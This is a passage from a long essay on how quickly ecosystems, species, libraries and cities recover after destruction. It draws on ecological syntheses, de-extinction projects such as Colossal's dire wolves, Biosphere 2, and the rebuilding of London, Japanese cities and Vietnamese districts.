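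They also ran computer models to find out why size matters so little. In two of the models, a system divided into separate modules took longer to change, much as heat spreads slowly through Simon's building with insulated rooms. Large ecosystems usually have more modules. But a drought can hit many parts of a forest at once, and a fire in one part can spread to the next. Modules may therefore protect a forest well against small shocks but poorly against one that reaches them all.

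### How far damaged ecosystems recover

The most optimistic synthesis is *Rapid Recovery of Damaged Ecosystems* (2009), in which Jones and Schmitz set out to test predictions that ecosystems would need centuries to recover from human damage, if they recovered at all. They gathered 240 studies of ecosystems after logging, oil spills, trawling, farming and other large disturbances had ended. In 83 studies everything measured had recovered, in 90 some of it had, and in 67 none of it had.

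Ecosystems that recovered often did so quickly, in about 10 years on average for many types, though forests took 42 years. Ecosystems that had suffered several kinds of damage at once took longest, at 56 years. Only 5% of the studies conclusively reported that an ecosystem had shifted irreversibly to another state.

These averages leave out anything that had not recovered. If five of ten polluted ponds clear within a decade and the other five are still green when the study ends, the average recovery time for the first five is a poor guide to the rest. However, Jones and Schmitz estimated that 54% of the studies with unrecovered measurements had probably ended too early to show whether recovery would occur. They also relied on the original researchers' judgement of what counted as recovered, and only 20% of the studies had data from before the damage.

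Nine years later, Holly Jones led a larger synthesis with less hopeful results, *Restoration and repair of Earth's damaged ecosystems* (Jones, Jones and colleagues, 2018). It used 400 studies to calculate how far each measurement still was from its value in an undamaged ecosystem. Damaged ecosystems were generally improving, at a median rate of 2.9% a year, but they rarely recovered completely, and recovery slowed over time. Half of the measurements came from ecosystems that had had ten years or less to recover.

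Active restoration, such as replanting, led to no faster or fuller recovery than ending the damage alone. This evidence against restoration is weaker than it seems, because only 16 studies compared the two approaches directly, and people may choose to restore the sites least likely to recover on their own.

Parts of the same ecosystem can recover at different rates. The synthesis *Structural and Functional Loss in Restored Wetland Ecosystems* (Moreno-Mateos, Power and colleagues, 2012) compared 621 restored or newly created wetlands with 556 reference wetlands. Water levels and flooding returned to normal immediately. Vertebrates reached reference levels within five years, invertebrates came close within ten, and plants took about thirty. After twenty years, the soil still stored only half as much carbon as soil in the reference wetlands.

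Even after 50 to 100 years, the wetlands' plants and animals had recovered to 77% of reference values on average, and processes such as carbon and nitrogen storage to 74%. But very few of the wetlands were that old. The 100-year data on plants and animals came from three sites, and the data on soil processes after more than 50 years came from seven wetlands. The researchers could not tell whether the wetlands had settled into a different state or were still recovering very slowly.

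Even a full recovery doesn't make up for what was lost in the meantime. A fishing village that goes without cod for thirty years never gets those catches back, even if the fish return. Moreno-Mateos, Barbier and colleagues (2017), in *Anthropogenic ecosystem disturbance and the recovery debt*, tried to measure such losses in 3,035 plots from 348 studies. In an average year of recovery, the number of organisms was 46–51% below its reference value, species diversity was 27–33% below, and the cycling of carbon and nitrogen was 31–42% below.

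These figures measure the average shortfall during recovery, which is not necessarily permanent. A forest that regrows steadily from nothing to its full size over forty years has an average shortfall of 50%, even though it recovers completely. The calculation also counts any value above the reference as damage, and in 1,377 of the 3,816 measurements, at least the starting value was above the reference. This makes sense for some measurements, because a high value can be a sign of damage. *Hydromorphological Restoration of Streams Does Not Ensure the Recovery of Ecosystem Functioning*, a 2026 synthesis of 66 studies, found more photosynthesis in degraded streams than in healthy ones. It is less clear that a temporary surplus of birds or seedlings should count as a loss.

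The stream synthesis also supports the less hopeful view more directly, because repairing a stream's shape and flow did not consistently restore its functions. For example, restored streams still removed less nitrate from the water than healthy ones did.

### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement about recovery comes from what researchers choose to measure. *Multidimensional tropical forest recovery* (Poorter, Craven and colleagues, 2021) measured twelve attributes of forests regrowing on abandoned farmland at 77 sites across the tropics. After 20 years, these attributes had reached 78% of their old-growth values on average, with a range from 33% to 100%. Soil took less than 10 years to reach 90% of its old-growth value, while forest structure and species diversity took 25 to 60 years. Biomass and species composition (which species are present, and in what proportions) took more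 than 120 years.

*Biodiversity resilience in a tropical rainforest* (Metz, Farwig and colleagues, 2026) shows the same pattern across 16 groups of organisms, including bacteria, animals and trees. The study surveyed 62 plots in Ecuador, including active farmland, forest regrowing on former pastures and cacao plantations, and old-growth forest. Within 30 years, the number of organisms and their diversity had returned to more than 90% of old-growth levels on average, but species composition had reached only about 75%.

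They described each group's recovery with two numbers: R, the share of the old-growth value that remains while people farm the land, and λ, the speed of return afterwards. After t years, the share recovered is

1 − (1 − R)e^(−λt)

For the species composition of trees on former cacao plantations, R is 0.01 and λ is 0.025 per year. The composition is therefore 53% recovered after 30 years and 90% recovered after a little more than 90 years. Going from 90% to 99% would take about another 90 years. Such a recovery keeps slowing down but never stops, which is one reason it is so hard to tell whether a wetland is still recovering slowly or has stopped recovering.

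On former pasture, bees needed an estimated 33 years to regain 90% of their old-growth composition, while ground mammals needed almost 300, and bacteria deep in the soil showed no recovery. The estimate for mammals is an extrapolation, since the oldest regrowing plot was only 38 years old.

Studies of older forests give some support to the long estimates. *Incomplete recovery of tree community composition and rare species after 120 years* compares forests of different ages in Panama. Tree diversity had recovered after 40 years and forest structure after 90, but rare species were still missing after 120. *Ecological Constraints on Tropical Forest Recovery Challenge the "Long-Term" Vision*, a 2026 review, reports that the effects of selective logging in Borneo were still visible in the trees after 35 years, and that regrowing tropical forests may need about 70 years to accumulate a normal amount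 of dead wood. *Regenerating forests around Taï National Park sustain biodiversity despite constrained floristic recovery* (2026) reports that in West Africa, too, diversity returned faster than the original mix of species.

Recovery also depends on what survives nearby. The regrowing plots in Ecuador were on average only 58 metres from the nearest forest, and forest covered 74% of the land within a kilometre, so birds and bats could carry in seeds and bees could pollinate the young trees. Metz and colleagues expect recovery to be extremely slow, or to stall, in regions with little forest left.

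The wetland data fit this explanation. Wetlands connected to rivers or tides recovered within 20 to 30 years, but isolated ones fed by rain or groundwater had not recovered after 50. Wetlands larger than 100 hectares also recovered sooner than small ones. Northern cod could recover because some cod survived, but extinct species cannot recover this way.

It is risky to apply results from small plots to very large forest losses. A cleared hectare can regrow from the rainforest around it. If most of the Amazon became grassland, many places would have no rainforest nearby, and recovery would probably take much longer than in Ecuador.

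Recovery times are usually counted from when the damage stops, but often it continues. Jones and colleagues were surprised to find lakes further from full recovery than forests, since the main organisms in a lake reproduce much faster than trees. They suggest that nutrients and other pollution from scattered sources keep entering lakes after a clean-up has officially begun. Most regrowing tropical forests are less than ten years old, and people tend to clear them again soon. Hurricanes end on their own, and in the study of recovery debts, ecosystems hit by them had the smallest shortfalls in diversity, carbon and nitrogen, after only two to seven years.

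### How common are thresholds?

If most ecosystems behaved like the murky lake, a small increase in pollution could push them past a threshold, causing a sudden change that is hard to reverse. In *Thresholds for ecological responses to global change do not emerge*, Hillebrand, Donohue and colleagues (2020) looked for such thresholds in 36 meta-analyses covering 4,601 measured effects of warming, fertiliser, fishing, species loss and other pressures. They reasoned that if thresholds were common, the effects should become much more varied once the pressure was strong enough for some ecosystems to tip, and should fall into separate groups, like the clear and murky states of a lake.

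Neither pattern was common. The size of the effects changed with the strength of the pressure in 23 of the 36 meta-analyses, but their variation changed significantly in only eight, and only three of those changes suggested a threshold. The effects did not fall into separate groups in any of the 36. Even weak pressures sometimes had very large effects. Hillebrand and colleagues concluded that managers should stop expecting to find thresholds they can use as safe limits.

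The results of Hillebrand and colleagues are better evidence that thresholds are hard to locate than that they don't exist. If a hundred lakes each turn murky suddenly, but at different nutrient levels, the share of murky lakes will rise smoothly as nutrient levels increase. When Hillebrand and colleagues tested their methods on simulated data, a moderate amount of random variation was enough to hide thresholds they had put there. They accept that their results do not rule thresholds out.

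Ecologists who study single places over long periods tend to see more sudden change. *Measuring components of ecological resilience in long-term ecological datasets* introduces a collection of studies, many based on old sediments, that found several cases of ecosystems reorganising in response to outside pressure. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, a 2026 review, still presents shallow lakes, coral reefs and dry grasslands as classic examples of ecosystems with alternative stable states. *Failures to disagree are essential for environmental science to effectively influence policy* argues that the dispute exists partly because ecologists study different systems at different scales, and because some reason from models while others rely on experiments and field studies.

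The famous cases may also make thresholds look more common than they are, because researchers have more reason to write about a lake that suddenly collapsed than one that slowly got worse. The 5% of studies in which Jones and Schmitz found irreversible shifts all came from a database that specifically collects examples of thresholds. Neither that 5% nor a list of dramatic collapses is a reliable estimate of how often damage to ecosystems is irreversible.

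Both views give reasons to reduce pressure on ecosystems. Hillebrand warns in idw's *Are tipping points suitable concepts for developing environmental policies?* (2020), a press release about the study, that people who wait for a clear tipping point may overlook small changes that add up, until they forget what a healthy ecosystem looks like. If a threshold exists but nobody knows where it is, every increase in pressure risks crossing it.

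The two views disagree more about whether trial and error is safe. If an ecosystem responds gradually and recovers along the same path, a fisheries manager can raise the catch a little, watch what happens and lower it again if the stock declines. If the ecosystem has a hidden threshold, the manager may not see the decline until returning the catch to its old level is no longer enough to reverse it.

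## Bringing back a species, building an ecosystem

The farmland plots in Ecuador recovered with help from the neighboring forest. An extinct species has no survivors to help it recover, so it is a harder test of whether destruction can be reversed. Gould's examples were the moa, a group of flightless birds from New Zealand, and the bluebuck, an antelope from southern Africa. He wrote that both took millions of years to evolve and that the last of each died from a single blow or shot.

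The moa are a strong example of how much faster destroying can be than building, even without modern science and even if we start timing long before that last blow. According to *An extremely low-density human population exterminated New Zealand moa* (2014), New Zealand had no more than 2,000 Polynesian settlers when the moa disappeared from the habitable parts of the eastern South Island. The settlers, who never numbered more than about one per hundred square kilometres, took less than 150 years to wipe out the birds by hunting them and clearing their habitat.

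The bluebuck died out around 1800, only 34 years after its first scientific description. Colossal Biosciences (2026), a Texas company that wants to recreate it, blames colonial hunters. But *Blue Turns to Gray*, an analysis of two bluebuck genomes, one of them more than 9,000 years old, found much less genetic diversity than in its living relatives, which suggests the population had been small for about ten thousand years. The bluebuck survived all that time, so rarity alone did not kill it, but rarity probably made it easy to wipe out, much as Lake Apopka was already vulnerable before its hurricane.

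### Waiting for evolution

Evolution won't produce the moa again, but it could in time produce other species to take the place of those lost. Davis, Faurby and Svenning (2018), in *Mammal diversity will take millions of years to recover from the current biodiversity crisis*, estimated how long that would take for mammals. They measured phylogenetic diversity, which is the total length, in years, of all the branches of the mammal family tree. They chose this over a count of species because a count gives a rat with dozens of close relatives the same weight as the aardvark, the only living member of its order.

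The pygmy sloth, for example, has only 8,900 years of evolutionary history of its own. If it died out, the other 5,418 species would make up the loss in 1.64 years, because each of them adds a year of history every year. Losing the aardvark would erase more than 75 million years of history, which would take about 14,000 years to make up at the same rate.

Extinctions over the past 130,000 years, many of them probably caused by people, have erased about 2.5 billion years of mammals' evolutionary history. Today's species could replace it in nearly 500,000 years if none of them died out or split in two. Davis and colleagues considered a more realistic case, in which conservation continues as it is for fifty years and extinctions then fall to their natural rate. After those fifty years, the loss would be about 4.3 billion years, and natural extinctions would keep offsetting much of the new history.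 Recovery would take 5–7 million years, and making up the losses of the next fifty years alone would take 3–5 million.

A burst of rapid evolution would hardly help. To recover within 500,000 years, mammals would have to split into more than 22,000 species, about 6,000 of them rats and their relatives. Many of these species would be nearly alike because they would have had little time to diverge. Large animals would be especially slow to return. Even if all extinctions stopped now, the typical mammal's body mass would take 4–5 million years to return to its old level.

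Islands can take even longer to recover. New Zealand has lost more than 70 bird species since people arrived, and simulations described in the Museum für Naturkunde Berlin's *From the moa to the kakapo* suggest that the number of species would take at least 50 million years to recover naturally. *The macroevolutionary impact of recent and imminent mammal extinctions on Madagascar* estimates that the island's non-flying mammals would need 2.9 million years to recover from the extinctions so far, but 23 million if the threatened species also die out, so most of the damage there can still be avoided.

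These estimates depend on natural rates of evolution that researchers infer from fossils and evolutionary trees, so they are best read as orders of magnitude. They also define recovery as regaining the number of species, even if the lost species never return. New Zealand could meet that definition and still have no moa, whereas the northern cod can recover as the same species.

### A cloned ibex and edited wolves

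Reversing an extinction directly is easiest when somebody has saved living cells. In 1999 biologists took skin samples from the last bucardo, or Pyrenean ibex, a wild goat, and froze them. She died in January 2000. *First birth of an animal from an extinct subspecies* (2009) describes how the team then put nuclei from her cells into domestic goat eggs whose own nuclei they had removed. They transferred 208 of the embryos to 57 females, which were either Spanish ibex or crosses between Spanish ibex and domestic goats. Seven became pregnant, and one carried a kid to term. The kid was born by caesarean section in 2003, looked normal, and died within minutes because its lungs were malformed.

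Even a healthy clone, which more attempts might have produced, would not have restored the bucardo. García-González and Margalida (2014), in *The Arguments against Cloning the Pyrenean Wild Goat*, point out that all the available tissue came from one old, infertile female, who was highly inbred and may have had hereditary heart disease. Cloning her could produce only females. More than a hundred wild goats of another subspecies were already thriving 20 kilometres from where she had lived, and García-González and Margalida argue that helping these goats spread would be cheaper and more likely to work.

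In April 2025, Colossal Biosciences announced that it had brought back the dire wolf, a large predator that lived in the Americas until roughly 10,000 years ago. No living dire wolf cells remain, so the company's scientists read DNA from a 13,000-year-old tooth and a 72,000-year-old skull. They then made 20 edits across 14 genes in grey wolf cells, cloned the cells and implanted the embryos in domestic dogs. Three pups survived. On its web page *Dire Wolf*, the company says it "successfully restored a once-eradicated species".

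Twenty edits are very few compared with the number of genetic differences between dire wolves and grey wolves. The company's chief scientist told Scientific American that the two species share 99.5% of their DNA. A wolf genome has about 2.4 billion letters, so the remaining 0.5% would be about 12 million differences. Most of them probably do nothing, but nobody knows which ones matter.

The International Union for Conservation of Nature's specialist group on the dog family, the IUCN SSC Canid Specialist Group, rejected the claim within two weeks. In *Conservation perspectives on gene editing in wild canids* (2025), it wrote that the pups are neither dire wolves nor proxies, the term for substitutes that fill an extinct species' role. It saw no evidence that the pups differ physically from grey wolves or resemble dire wolves, whose behaviour nobody has observed. The mammoths and giant ground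 sloths that dire wolves hunted are also extinct. The group did think gene editing might help living species, for example by adding genetic diversity to small inbred populations.

Part of this dispute is about what a species is. According to *The bluebuck, rebuilt* (Bega, 2026), Colossal says it aims for animals with the defining traits of the extinct species, not perfect genetic copies. People who define a species by its ancestry will never accept an edited grey wolf as a dire wolf, while those who define it by what it does in nature could in principle, but would first want to see the animal do it. The company has no plans to release the animals. Colossal Biosciences' *IUCN SSC Alignment*, its own account of how it meets the IUCN's principles, calls them "our proxy dire wolves", a smaller claim than the one on its website.

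Two more pups were born in the autumn of 2026, bringing the total to five. Lapointe (2026) reports in *Colossal Biosciences Unveils 2 New Dire Wolf Pups* that they are clones of each other but come from a different grey wolf than the first three. The company says its populations will get their genetic diversity from many unrelated grey wolf donors. That could keep the animals healthy, but the diversity would be that of grey wolves.

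### The moa and the bluebuck in 2026

Colossal is working on both of Gould's animals. For the moa, it is developing an artificial egg, because no living bird lays an egg large enough. A giant moa's egg had about eight times the volume of an emu's. In May 2026 Colossal announced that it had hatched 26 chicks from artificial shells made of a silicone membrane in a rigid cup. The membrane lets in enough oxygen from ordinary air, while most earlier shell-less systems needed concentrated oxygen, which can damage an embryo's DNA.

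The invention replaces only the shell. Larson (2026), in *This chick hatched from an artificial egg*, explains that the company's staff poured in the contents of eggs that hens had laid a day or two earlier. A real hen had therefore done everything up to that point. The company hasn't said how many eggs failed. Editing a bird is harder than editing a wolf, because the embryo in a freshly laid egg already has around 50,000 cells. Researchers have to edit the cells that will become sperm and eggs, put them into living birds and breed from those birds. This works in chickens but has failed in most other birds.

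The moa project was still sequencing genomes in May and hadn't chosen a living bird to edit, according to Daily Sabah's *US firm hatches chicks from artificial egg to revive extinct species*. But Colossal's chief executive said in October that a moa could arrive by the early 2030s, but that this might change, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Biotech firm Colossal set to return extinct bird’s egg to New Zealand* (2026).

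The bluebuck project became public in April 2026 and is also at an early stage. Discover's *Colossal Plans De-Extinction Project for the Bluebuck* reports that the company has a genome from a museum specimen in Sweden and has made stem cells from the roan antelope, into which it plans to edit bluebuck traits such as the coat colour and smaller body. The article describes the roan as the bluebuck's closest living relative, but *Blue Turns to Gray* found the sable antelope to be closer. Many supposed bluebucks in museums have turned out to be roan or sable antelopes, so few specimens are available to show how bluebucks differed from one another.

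Nobody has yet restored an extinct species, and these projects give little reason to expect that anyone soon will. But the tools are improving quickly, so the projects are only weak evidence that it can't be done. In 2020 American biologists cloned a black-footed ferret from cells frozen in 1988, and in 2024 another clone from the same cells gave birth to healthy young. That species still had living members, which supplied mates for the clones and a population for their young to join.

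### What a genome leaves out

A single animal's genome contains only some of the gene variants in its population. If N unrelated animals start a new population, they carry on average a fraction 1 − 1/(2N) of the old population's heterozygosity, which is the chance that two copies of a gene picked at random will differ. Rare variants are much more likely to be lost. A variant that makes up a fraction p of all copies of a gene has a probability of 1 − (1 − p)^(2N) of being present in at least one founder.

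| Founders | Heterozygosity kept | Chance of keeping a variant with a frequency of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 4% |
| 14 | 96% | 25% |
| 100 | 99.5% | 87% |

A few founders therefore keep most of the ordinary variation but lose most of the rare variants, including some that might protect against a future disease. Heterozygosity then keeps falling as long as the population stays small.

An animal's genes don't contain everything it needs. Young songbirds, for example, learn their songs from older ones. The regent honeyeater has become so rare in Australia that some males grow up without hearing their own species' song and sing those of other species instead. If moa were brought back, the first chicks would have no older moa to learn from.

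Animals also get many of their microbes from their parents. A young koala eats special droppings from its mother, which supply the gut bacteria it needs to digest eucalyptus leaves. If moa depended on microbes found only in moa, those microbes probably died out too, and a genome read from moa bone would not restore them.

Lack of a suitable habitat can be a separate obstacle. The bucardo's mountains had hardly changed, and biologists understood the threats to it well, so the main obstacle was a lack of genetic variety. A dire wolf would lack both genetic variety and its prey. New Zealand still has forests, but they now contain deer, possums and stoats, which the moa never lived alongside.

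### How few survivors are enough

Some species have recovered from very small numbers. In 1980 only five black robins were left, all on the Chatham Islands east of New Zealand, and only one female, Old Blue, was breeding successfully. Conservationists led by Don Merton gave her eggs to other small birds to hatch, so that she would lay again. There are now more than 200 black robins, all descended from her and one male.

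The California condor was down to 22 birds in 1982. By 1987 biologists had caught all 27 that were left and started breeding them in zoos. They began releasing condors in 1992, and there are now more than 500, over half of them in the wild. The whole population descends from about 14 founders.

The condor's recovery did not restore everything that used to come with the species. Some of the first birds released perched on power lines and approached people, so keepers taught later ones to avoid power poles and housed them with older condors. A species of louse that lived only on condors apparently died out, possibly because vets treated the captive birds for parasites. Condors still depend on people, who regularly catch them to test and treat them for lead poisoning, which they get from eating bullet fragments in carcasses.

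The robin rescue unintentionally helped a harmful habit spread. Some females laid eggs on the rim of the nest, where they would not hatch, and conservationists pushed these eggs back in. The habit seems to have been inherited, and saving the eggs removed the selection that would normally have kept it rare. By 1989 more than half of the females had the habit. It became much rarer once people left the eggs alone.

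Successful rescues are better known than failed ones, which makes small populations look safer than they are. The last dusky seaside sparrows, in Florida, were all males, and the final one died in 1987. In Hawaii, biologists knew of three remaining po'ouli, a small forest bird, but could not breed them. One died in captivity in 2004, and nobody has seen the others since.

A species thus usually passes the point of no return before its last member dies. The bucardo had passed it by the time the only survivor was an infertile female. The black robins came close to it, but they still had one productive pair and people who knew how to help. Frozen cells can delay that point, as they did for some of the ferret's lost genes, but only if somebody collects them in time. A modest effort to prevent irreversible loss achieves far more before this point than a huge effort does after it.

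### Biosphere 2

Building an ecosystem might seem harder than restoring one animal, because an ecosystem contains thousands of species. The most ambitious attempt to build one was Biosphere 2, a sealed glass building in Arizona that covered 1.3 hectares and held a small rainforest, a savannah, a desert, a marsh, an ocean with a coral reef, and a farm. Eight people lived inside from September 1991 to September 1993. They were supposed to get all their food, water and air from the plants, animals and microbes around them.

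The project did not work as planned. In a 1996 review in *Science*, the ecologists Joel Cohen and David Tilman put its cost at about $200 million between 1984 and 1991. Within sixteen months, oxygen had fallen from 21% of the air to about 14%, comparable to conditions at an altitude of more than 5,000 metres, and the managers had to pump in more oxygen.

The builders had filled the farm and other areas with compost-rich soil, and its microbes used up oxygen faster than the plants produced it. Microbes release roughly one molecule of carbon dioxide for each molecule of oxygen they use, so carbon dioxide should have risen to around 7% of the air, but it stayed below 1%. The geochemist Jeffrey Severinghaus and his colleagues traced most of the missing carbon dioxide to the building's bare concrete, which had absorbed it and turned it into calcium carbonate. That kept the carbon dioxide from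 reaching a deadly level, but it also trapped oxygen that the plants could otherwise have released again.

Of the 25 vertebrate species, 19 died out. So did all the pollinators, so most of the plants would eventually have died out too. Vines overran other plants, and cockroaches and ants multiplied. The designers had expected some losses and added extra species to allow for them. Cohen and Tilman concluded that nobody yet knew how to build a system that does for people what natural ecosystems do for free.

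This was a single experiment, though, and a first attempt. The first crew grew more than 80% of their own food. Engineers sealed the concrete before a second crew arrived in 1994, and that crew grew all its food until a dispute over management ended the mission after six months. Much of the difficulty also came from sealing such a small space. The Earth has about 500 times as much air above each square metre of ground as Biosphere 2 had, so an imbalance that used up a third of the oxygen there in sixteen months would take centuries to do the same outdoors.

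### The forest on Ascension Island

Ascension, a volcanic island in the South Atlantic, was mostly bare rock and cinders when Charles Darwin stopped there in 1836. The botanist Joseph Hooker visited in 1843 and advised the Royal Navy, which had a base there, to plant trees on the island's highest mountain so they would catch moisture from passing clouds. From 1850, ships brought plants from Kew Gardens in London and from several continents. Eucalyptus, bamboo and bananas were growing there by the late 1870s, and within about a century a cloud forest covered the top of the mountain.

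Nobody planned how these species would fit together. The ecologist David Wilkinson drew attention to this in 2004, because many ecologists had assumed that a complex forest needs species that have evolved together for a very long time. Most of the plant species on Ascension had never grown together before, but their existing traits happened to suit the place and one another. The sailors and gardeners planted whatever they could get, and the plants unsuited to the conditions died. Failures in this trial and error did little harm, because there was a whole mountain to work on and nothing depended on any one species.

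Biosphere 2 was a sealed building with almost no room for error. It had to keep eight people alive from the first day and was meant to keep most of its species. Ascension had open air and rain, and any plant that survived was acceptable. Ascension's forest is good evidence that people can build a working ecosystem quickly without understanding it well, but only if they don't much mind which species it ends up with.

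The forest was also quick to build because its parts already existed. The tree species had evolved over millions of years and, like Hora's subassemblies, were ready to use, so the Navy only had to plant them. If a fire destroyed the forest, gardeners could replant it with the same species, which still grow elsewhere.

The island's own plants could not be replaced in that way. Ascension had a handful of plant species found nowhere else, and introduced plants and grazing animals crowded out or ate several of them. One was a tiny parsley fern, which the IUCN declared extinct in 2003. Six years later botanists found four plants on the mountain and sent material to Kew, where new ferns were grown from it. Nobody has found the other species that disappeared.

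## Cities, knowledge and institutions after destruction

Like a lost species, a lost book may be recoverable from a single surviving copy. Gould wrote that a day of fire destroyed a thousand years of knowledge in the library of Alexandria and centuries of building in London. The Alexandria example is probably wrong, and the London example leaves out how fast Londoners rebuilt.

### The library of Alexandria

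The Greek kings of Egypt founded the library of Alexandria in the early third century BC. In different stories, it was destroyed by Julius Caesar, whose soldiers started a fire at the harbour in 48 BC, by the Christians who destroyed the temple of Serapis in about 391, or by the Arab conquerors of 642. Many historians also suspect the emperor Aurelian, whose troops wrecked the palace quarter in the 270s. These events span almost seven hundred years, and scholars went on working in Alexandria long after Caesar's fire.

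In *Alexandria*, the papyrus expert Roger Bagnall (2002) doubts both the reported size of the city's library and the importance of any one fire. Ancient writers credit the library with 200,000 to 700,000 rolls. Bagnall counted about 625 Greek authors known to have lived before the end of the third century BC. Even at a generous fifty rolls each, their complete works would have come to about 31,000 rolls. A library of 500,000 rolls would have had to hold sixteen copies of everything, or works by a huge number of authors who are now unknown.

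Bagnall also points out that papyrus wears out, especially in a damp coastal city. Even without a fire, librarians would have had to recopy the whole collection every few centuries, and at some point the rulers of Egypt stopped paying for that. In his view, the library disappeared because they no longer had the will or the means to maintain it, and its disappearance did not cause a dark age.

This argument doesn't rule out a fire that burned the only copies of some works, but it does mean that Alexandria is a good example of irreversible loss rather than of destruction being faster than building. Sophocles wrote more than 120 plays, of which seven survive complete because scribes elsewhere kept copying them. The rest are permanently lost apart from fragments, and most probably disappeared slowly as old copies wore out.

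### London after 1666

The Great Fire of London burned for four days in September 1666 and destroyed about 13,200 houses, 87 parish churches and St Paul's Cathedral. Within months, Parliament passed a rebuilding act that required brick or stone walls. A special court settled disputes between landlords and tenants over who should pay for rebuilding, which could otherwise have delayed the work for years.

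After the Great Fire of 1666, some parts of London recovered much sooner than others, as happened in the restored wetlands. Londoners had rebuilt most of the houses by the early 1670s. Work on the churches lasted until about the 1690s, and about 40% of them were never rebuilt. St Paul's was not officially finished until 1711.

London had taken centuries to grow because its trade and population grew slowly. The Great Fire of 1666 destroyed neither, so Londoners could rebuild much faster. The medieval cathedral, however, was never restored, and Christopher Wren's new St Paul's took its place.

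The fire also burned a large stock of books that booksellers had stored in the crypt under St Paul's. Shakespeare's Third Folio is rarer than the Second, probably because many unsold copies burned. The plays survived because printed copies already existed in many other places.

### Bombed cities in Japan

London is only one city, and its recovery is famous. *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (Davis and Weinstein, 2002) covers 303 Japanese cities. American bombers in the Second World War destroyed almost half of all buildings in the 66 cities they targeted and killed 300,000 people, but about 80% of the cities in the study were virtually untouched.

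Davis and Weinstein tested whether the bombing had permanently changed the relative sizes of cities. They compared each city's growth between 1940 and 1947 with its growth afterwards, using deaths and destroyed buildings per resident to isolate the part of the wartime change caused by bombing. The coefficient linking wartime growth to later growth would be 0 if the damage were permanent, because wartime losses would then have no bearing on later growth, and −1 if cities made up the whole loss.

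The coefficient was −1.05 by 1960. When Davis and Weinstein controlled for each city's prewar growth rate, it was −0.76 by 1960 and −1.03 by 1965. The typical city had therefore regained at least three-quarters of its lost relative size within 15 years of the war, and all of it within 20. Reconstruction money aimed at particular cities explains little of this recovery. In the four worst-hit cities, it accounted for less than one percentage point of growth between 1947 and 1960, when their populations grew by 55–96%.

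Most of the people who left bombed cities were refugees who could later go home. Among cities with casualties, deaths averaged only about 1% of the population. Even Hiroshima, where the atomic bomb immediately killed more than a fifth of residents, returned to its earlier growth trend, though more slowly. *A Search for Multiple Equilibria in Urban Industrial Structure* (Davis and Weinstein, 2004) found that bombed cities typically regained even the specific industries they had before.

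One explanation for the recovery of bombed cities is that geography matters a great deal, since a bomb doesn't move a harbour or a river. But *The Economic Dynamics of City Structure*, which uses data on individual city blocks in Hiroshima, finds that the destroyed centre was again the main hub of economic activity within five years, and that its natural advantages and transport links do not explain why. Yamagishi (2023) attributes the recovery to the benefits firms and residents get from being near one another, together with an expectation that the centre would recover. A shopkeeper reopens downtown if she thinks other shopkeepers will. If this explanation is right, the centre might have stayed empty had people expected it to, and one city's recovery is weaker evidence that another will recover.

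Population is also a crude measure of recovery, because each new resident offsets a death in the count. And a city's total population can recover while parts of the city suffer lasting damage. Broadstreet's *Legacies of Wartime Destruction* links the firebombing of Tokyo to slightly worse social and economic outcomes that lasted for decades, although the city as a whole recovered.

### Bombed districts in Vietnam

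Unlike Japan, which was already an industrial country in 1940, Vietnam was one of the poorest countries in the world. The United States and its allies dropped at least three times the weight of bombs on Indochina that the US Air Force dropped in all of the Second World War. Some economists would expect damage on that scale to create a poverty trap, in which people stay poor because they are too poor to save and invest.

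Miguel and Roland (2011), in *The long-run impact of bombing Vietnam*, looked for such traps in 584 districts. About 70% of the bombs, missiles and rockets had fallen on a tenth of them. Simply comparing heavily and lightly bombed districts could mislead, because the military may have chosen places that were already poor. They therefore used each district's distance from the 17th parallel, the wartime border between North and South, to predict how heavily it was bombed. The heaviest bombing was near this border, which American and Soviet negotiators had chosen for reasons that had little to do with the local economy.

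By this method, going from no bombing to the average amount raised the poverty rate in 1999 by 0.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.9 to 3.5). The average poverty rate was 41%, so the effect was small at most. Heavily bombed provinces seem to have been somewhat poorer in the early 1990s, but their consumption then grew faster, and by 2002 they were about level with the rest. Their households were, if anything, more likely to have electricity.

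Miguel and Roland later learned from other researchers that they had placed the districts about two degrees of latitude too far north. Their *Corrigendum to "The long-run impact of bombing Vietnam"* (2023) reports that correcting the error changed the estimates only modestly.

Vietnam's government probably helped the recovery. In 1985 it invested 50% more per person in the more heavily bombed provinces than in the others. This investment is also the main weakness of the study as evidence of full recovery, because if lightly bombed districts paid to rebuild heavily bombed ones, the two groups could end up equal but both poorer than they would have been without the war. In 2005 income per person was about $3,300 in Vietnam and $8,700 in Thailand, but the countries differed in so many other ways that nobody can say how much of the gap is due to the war.

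The results may not apply to weaker states either. Miguel and Roland note that countries that recover well are more likely to collect the statistics such a study needs, while a country whose institutions have collapsed, such as Somalia, may leave no data. *Apocalypse Laos* (Riaño and Valencia, 2021) describes a less hopeful case in Vietnam's neighbour, where areas bombed by the United States were still poorer decades later. Many of the bombs never exploded, and they still kill farmers and keep land out of use, so the damage has continued, as it does in lakes that go on receiving fertiliser after a clean-up.

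### Why buildings come back

John Stuart Mill, in *The Principles of Political Economy* (1848), had already tried to explain why countries recover so quickly from wars and earthquakes. He argued that most of a country's wealth wears out or gets used up quickly, and people are constantly replacing it. An invading army destroys grain, tools and clothes that the inhabitants would soon have consumed and had to produce again anyway. The recovery astonishes people, he thought, because they imagine wealth as something a country stores up and keeps.

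In a simple model, a town produces goods worth B each year, and a fraction δ of its stock wears out each year, so the stock settles at B/δ. If an army destroys part of the stock and the town keeps producing at the same rate, the shortfall after t years is e^(−δt) times its original size. The town therefore makes up half the loss in 0.69/δ years, which is about 3.5 years for tools that last five years on average and about 35 years for houses that last fifty.

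London and the Japanese cities rebuilt their housing much sooner than that, so normal replacement cannot fully explain their recovery. People must have built faster than usual, and they could do so because they still knew how. Mill argued that a quick recovery depends on the working population surviving and not starving, because it then still has its skill and knowledge, and usually its land and some of its sturdier buildings.

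Hiroshima's recovery suggests that the people who rebuild a city can come from elsewhere. The city lost a fifth of its people, but the rest of Japan had builders, teachers and engineers who could move there. A disaster that struck every city at once would leave no such reserve. In *Societal Complexity and Diminishing Returns in Security*, Nader Elhefnawy (2004) argues that advanced societies are losing the spare people and resources they need to absorb shocks. But his evidence is mostly slowing economic growth, which is an indirect measure, because a country can grow slowly and still have plenty in reserve.

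Mill's explanation also fits the Library of Alexandria. If wealth lasts only because people keep replacing it, a library can disappear without any attack when people stop replacing its books.

### The slave trade and trust

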